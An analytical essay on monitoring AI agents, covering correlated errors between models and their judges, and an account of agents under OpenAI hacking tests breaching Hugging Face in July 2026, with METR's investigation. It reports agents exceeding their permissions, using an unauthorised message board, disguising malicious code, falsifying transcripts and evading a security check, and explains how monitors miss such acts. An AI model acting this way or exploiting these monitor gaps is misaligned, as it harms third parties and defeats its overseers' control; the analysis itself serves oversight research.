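Many safety controls judge one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company found this inadequate for an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI suspended the model's internal use, trained it further and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence.

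If this monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The pause gives the user time that the operator in Tempe did not have. But the user is also waiting for the result, and in the test with planted commands, users readily approved the agent's proposed actions.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that everything they missed was low severity. It gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and the model did not always repeat its misbehaviour in the replays.

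The severity ratings also look lenient. One command the safeguards missed was to end every process the model had permission to end on a machine, and it did no damage because it timed out. A rating used to judge a monitor should depend on what the command would have done.

OpenAI says it made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often without weakening it. Without figures for both false alarms and misses, outsiders cannot tell whether the monitor improved or only became less sensitive.

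An agent's written reasoning can reveal a purpose that its actions alone do not show. In one of OpenAI's cases, the model wrote that it was trying to get around a security check. But a monitor that reads the reasoning also reads the agent's justifications for its behaviour, so Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated check. A monitor that resembles the agent may find those justifications especially convincing.

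### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had more options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

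Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the other leaderboard. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than an average pair, by about 13 points on HELM and 5 on the other leaderboard. A monitor from another company may therefore add little independence if both models are very accurate.

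Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models that both choose the right answer count as making the same error.

Agreement on wrong answers differs from r, which concerns how often both models are wrong. Both quantities matter when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues had the best model from each provider judge other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The judges gave less accurate models too much credit because they accepted any wrong answer that matched their own.

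Suppose a model and its judge each get 20 percent of questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors are independent and random, the judge accepts 0.2 × 1/3, or about 7 percent, of the model's wrong answers. If the correlation r between their errors is 1/2, the judge is wrong on 60 percent of the questions the model got wrong. If they pick the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, as on HELM, the judge accepts 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, of the model's wrong answers.

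Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models' answers coincide, computed from the probabilities each gives to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies, a and b. For questions with k options, it is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1). Two models that are each right 80 percent of the time on four-option questions would agree 65 percent of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, CAPA is about 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated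 models would.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 when the researchers held the judged model's accuracy constant. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

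Similarity also rose with ability across 130 models, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. The difficulty of the questions did not seem to explain the trend. If it continues, better models will be harder for people to check and less independent when they check each other.

In another experiment in the same paper, Goel and colleagues paired small language models with larger ones on 15 tasks, which allows a rough estimate of r. According to the published averages, the larger models were wrong in 13.7 percent of cases after training on correct answers, the smaller ones in 20.8 percent, and both in 10.8 percent. The smaller model was wrong in 79 percent of the cases that the larger one got wrong, so r is about 0.7, above the level nuclear engineers call high dependence. The smaller model could have caught about a fifth of the larger model's errors, whereas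 an independent model of the same accuracy would have caught about four fifths. The models had trained on the same tasks, and pooling easy tasks with hard ones raises r, so two monitors with less in common could do better.

### A model watching a similar model

Recognising a harmful action, such as a command that would delete a customer database, is a different task from answering a hard exam question and may be much easier. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one. They also found only correlations. To show that similarity causes lenient judging, they would have had to make a model less similar without making it worse.

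The results are most relevant to honest mistakes. If an agent misreads what the user has permitted, a similar monitor may make the same mistake. If the agent knows it is exceeding its task, as many agents in the July attack did, the monitor does not need to know anything the agent missed. It has to disapprove of the action and report it, and tests of knowledge do not measure whether it will.

When adding a second monitor, a weaker one can be the better choice if it is different enough from the first. For example, a second monitor that misses 10 percent of harmful runs overall, but has an r of 1/2 with the first, misses 55 percent of the runs the first missed. One that misses 30 percent overall, but has an r of 1/7 with the first, misses 40 percent of those runs.

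In its investigation of real agents, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and nearly all the rest ran on an internal OpenAI model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

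When the researchers had the model review the case again, it suggested that its first review might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents had approved the submission. The second review was therefore less accurate than the first. METR did not try a model from another developer, so similarity may not be the cause. Any model might be swayed by millions of words written from the agent's point of view. METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors its AI readers made.

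### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Several people and systems had detected something wrong earlier. The table follows OpenAI's technical report, except for the date Hugging Face noticed.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | Response |
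|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Those in charge of incident response still did not grasp the message board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring systems, after agents had overloaded an internal service | Staff took the service offline, made changes and resumed testing on 7 July |
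| About 13–15 July | Hugging Face | It contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI staff investigating that alert | They connected the activity to the breach and informed Hugging Face |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The disclosure appeared on a Thursday, so Hugging Face probably noticed the intrusion two to four days after the agents first obtained its data. OpenAI took nine days to realise its own agents were involved, and even the alert on 19 July came from different activity inside its systems, not from the breach.

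The monitoring tool raised an alarm two weeks before the breach, and people reviewed it, so a lack of alarms does not explain the delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs, and OpenAI agrees that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

The reviewers did have a plausible innocent explanation, because the agents were taking a hacking test and suspicious network activity was part of their assigned work. A second reviewer with the same explanation would probably have reached the same conclusion. The team that had seen the message board in May had information that could have changed that conclusion.

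According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face uses language models to sort security signals, and connecting several of those signals revealed the intrusion. This check was independent of OpenAI's in the most useful ways. It used different data and software, and Hugging Face had no reason to expect hacking on its production systems, so it had no ready innocent explanation for the signals. But a victim can detect an attack only after it reaches their systems.

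The number of agents involved also shows how much the monitoring failures had in common. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, some 700 of which joined the attack. If a monitor had a 1 percent chance of catching each of those 700 runs, independently of the others, it would have had less than one chance in a thousand of missing them all. Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring of written reasoning on internal coding and less on research tests like this one. A monitor misses every run outside its coverage, however well it works elsewhere.

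Even a short delay can be too long. The long-running model described earlier posted a result on a public website after OpenAI had told it to share results only internally. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but participants in a public contest had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

### What OpenAI added after the breach

OpenAI extended its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. The monitors check reasoning, actions and sequences of activity for signs of behavior such as deception, data theft and sabotage. OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.

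OpenAI's most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers.

Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The rule is also workable only if false alarms are rare. If each of the 1,009 daily flags in the earlier example took a reviewer 30 minutes to settle, the developer would need 21 reviewers on duty around the clock. Limiting the rule to the most serious alerts makes it manageable, but then much depends on how well the monitor rates severity.

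OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of such behaviour after studying this incident, and it has not given a false-alarm rate. The page would also have helped only if it got a better response than the alert of 27 June did. In a separate preliminary experiment, a model that reviews an agent's riskier actions flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tested.

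Neither test measures what a second monitor adds. OpenAI reports each monitor's results separately, and METR did not examine the safeguards. Neither company's published work on the breach compares one monitor with several on the same agent traffic. Most of the data for such a comparison must already exist, since OpenAI has applied its newer methods to millions of past runs. OpenAI would need to publish how many harmful runs each monitor missed and how many both missed.

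OpenAI concluded from the breach that security controls should overlap and be independent of each other. Some of its additions follow this principle well. New sensors on its computers and networks use different evidence than a model that reads reasoning does, so a persuasive explanation in the transcript should not affect them. OpenAI is also adding tripwires for intruders and automatic probes that test whether its controls still work.

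Two monitors are more likely to make the same error if they read the same transcript. METR estimates that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. The falsifications it found were small tests and easy to spot, but a more thorough one could mislead every monitor that relied on the transcript.

### Investigators from outside

OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine what its agents had done. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

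The investigators were only partly independent of OpenAI. They worked for other organisations and drew their own conclusions, but OpenAI chose the dates and supplied the data. OpenAI had restricted access to the internal model behind most of the attack, and the investigators could not run it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

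The investigators could check some of what they received. In their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To test the new collection, they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board, looked for the runs that had written them, and concluded that the collection covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. The larger collection also let them correct a mistake about who had organised the work. They had taken one agent's name for the name of a project phase.

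METR acknowledges that it also depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected decisions about drafting and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive conclusions.

The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's planned changes would be enough. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to examine how the behaviour arose in training and whether the developer's planned changes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The public therefore still depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of whether the measures it has taken since July work.
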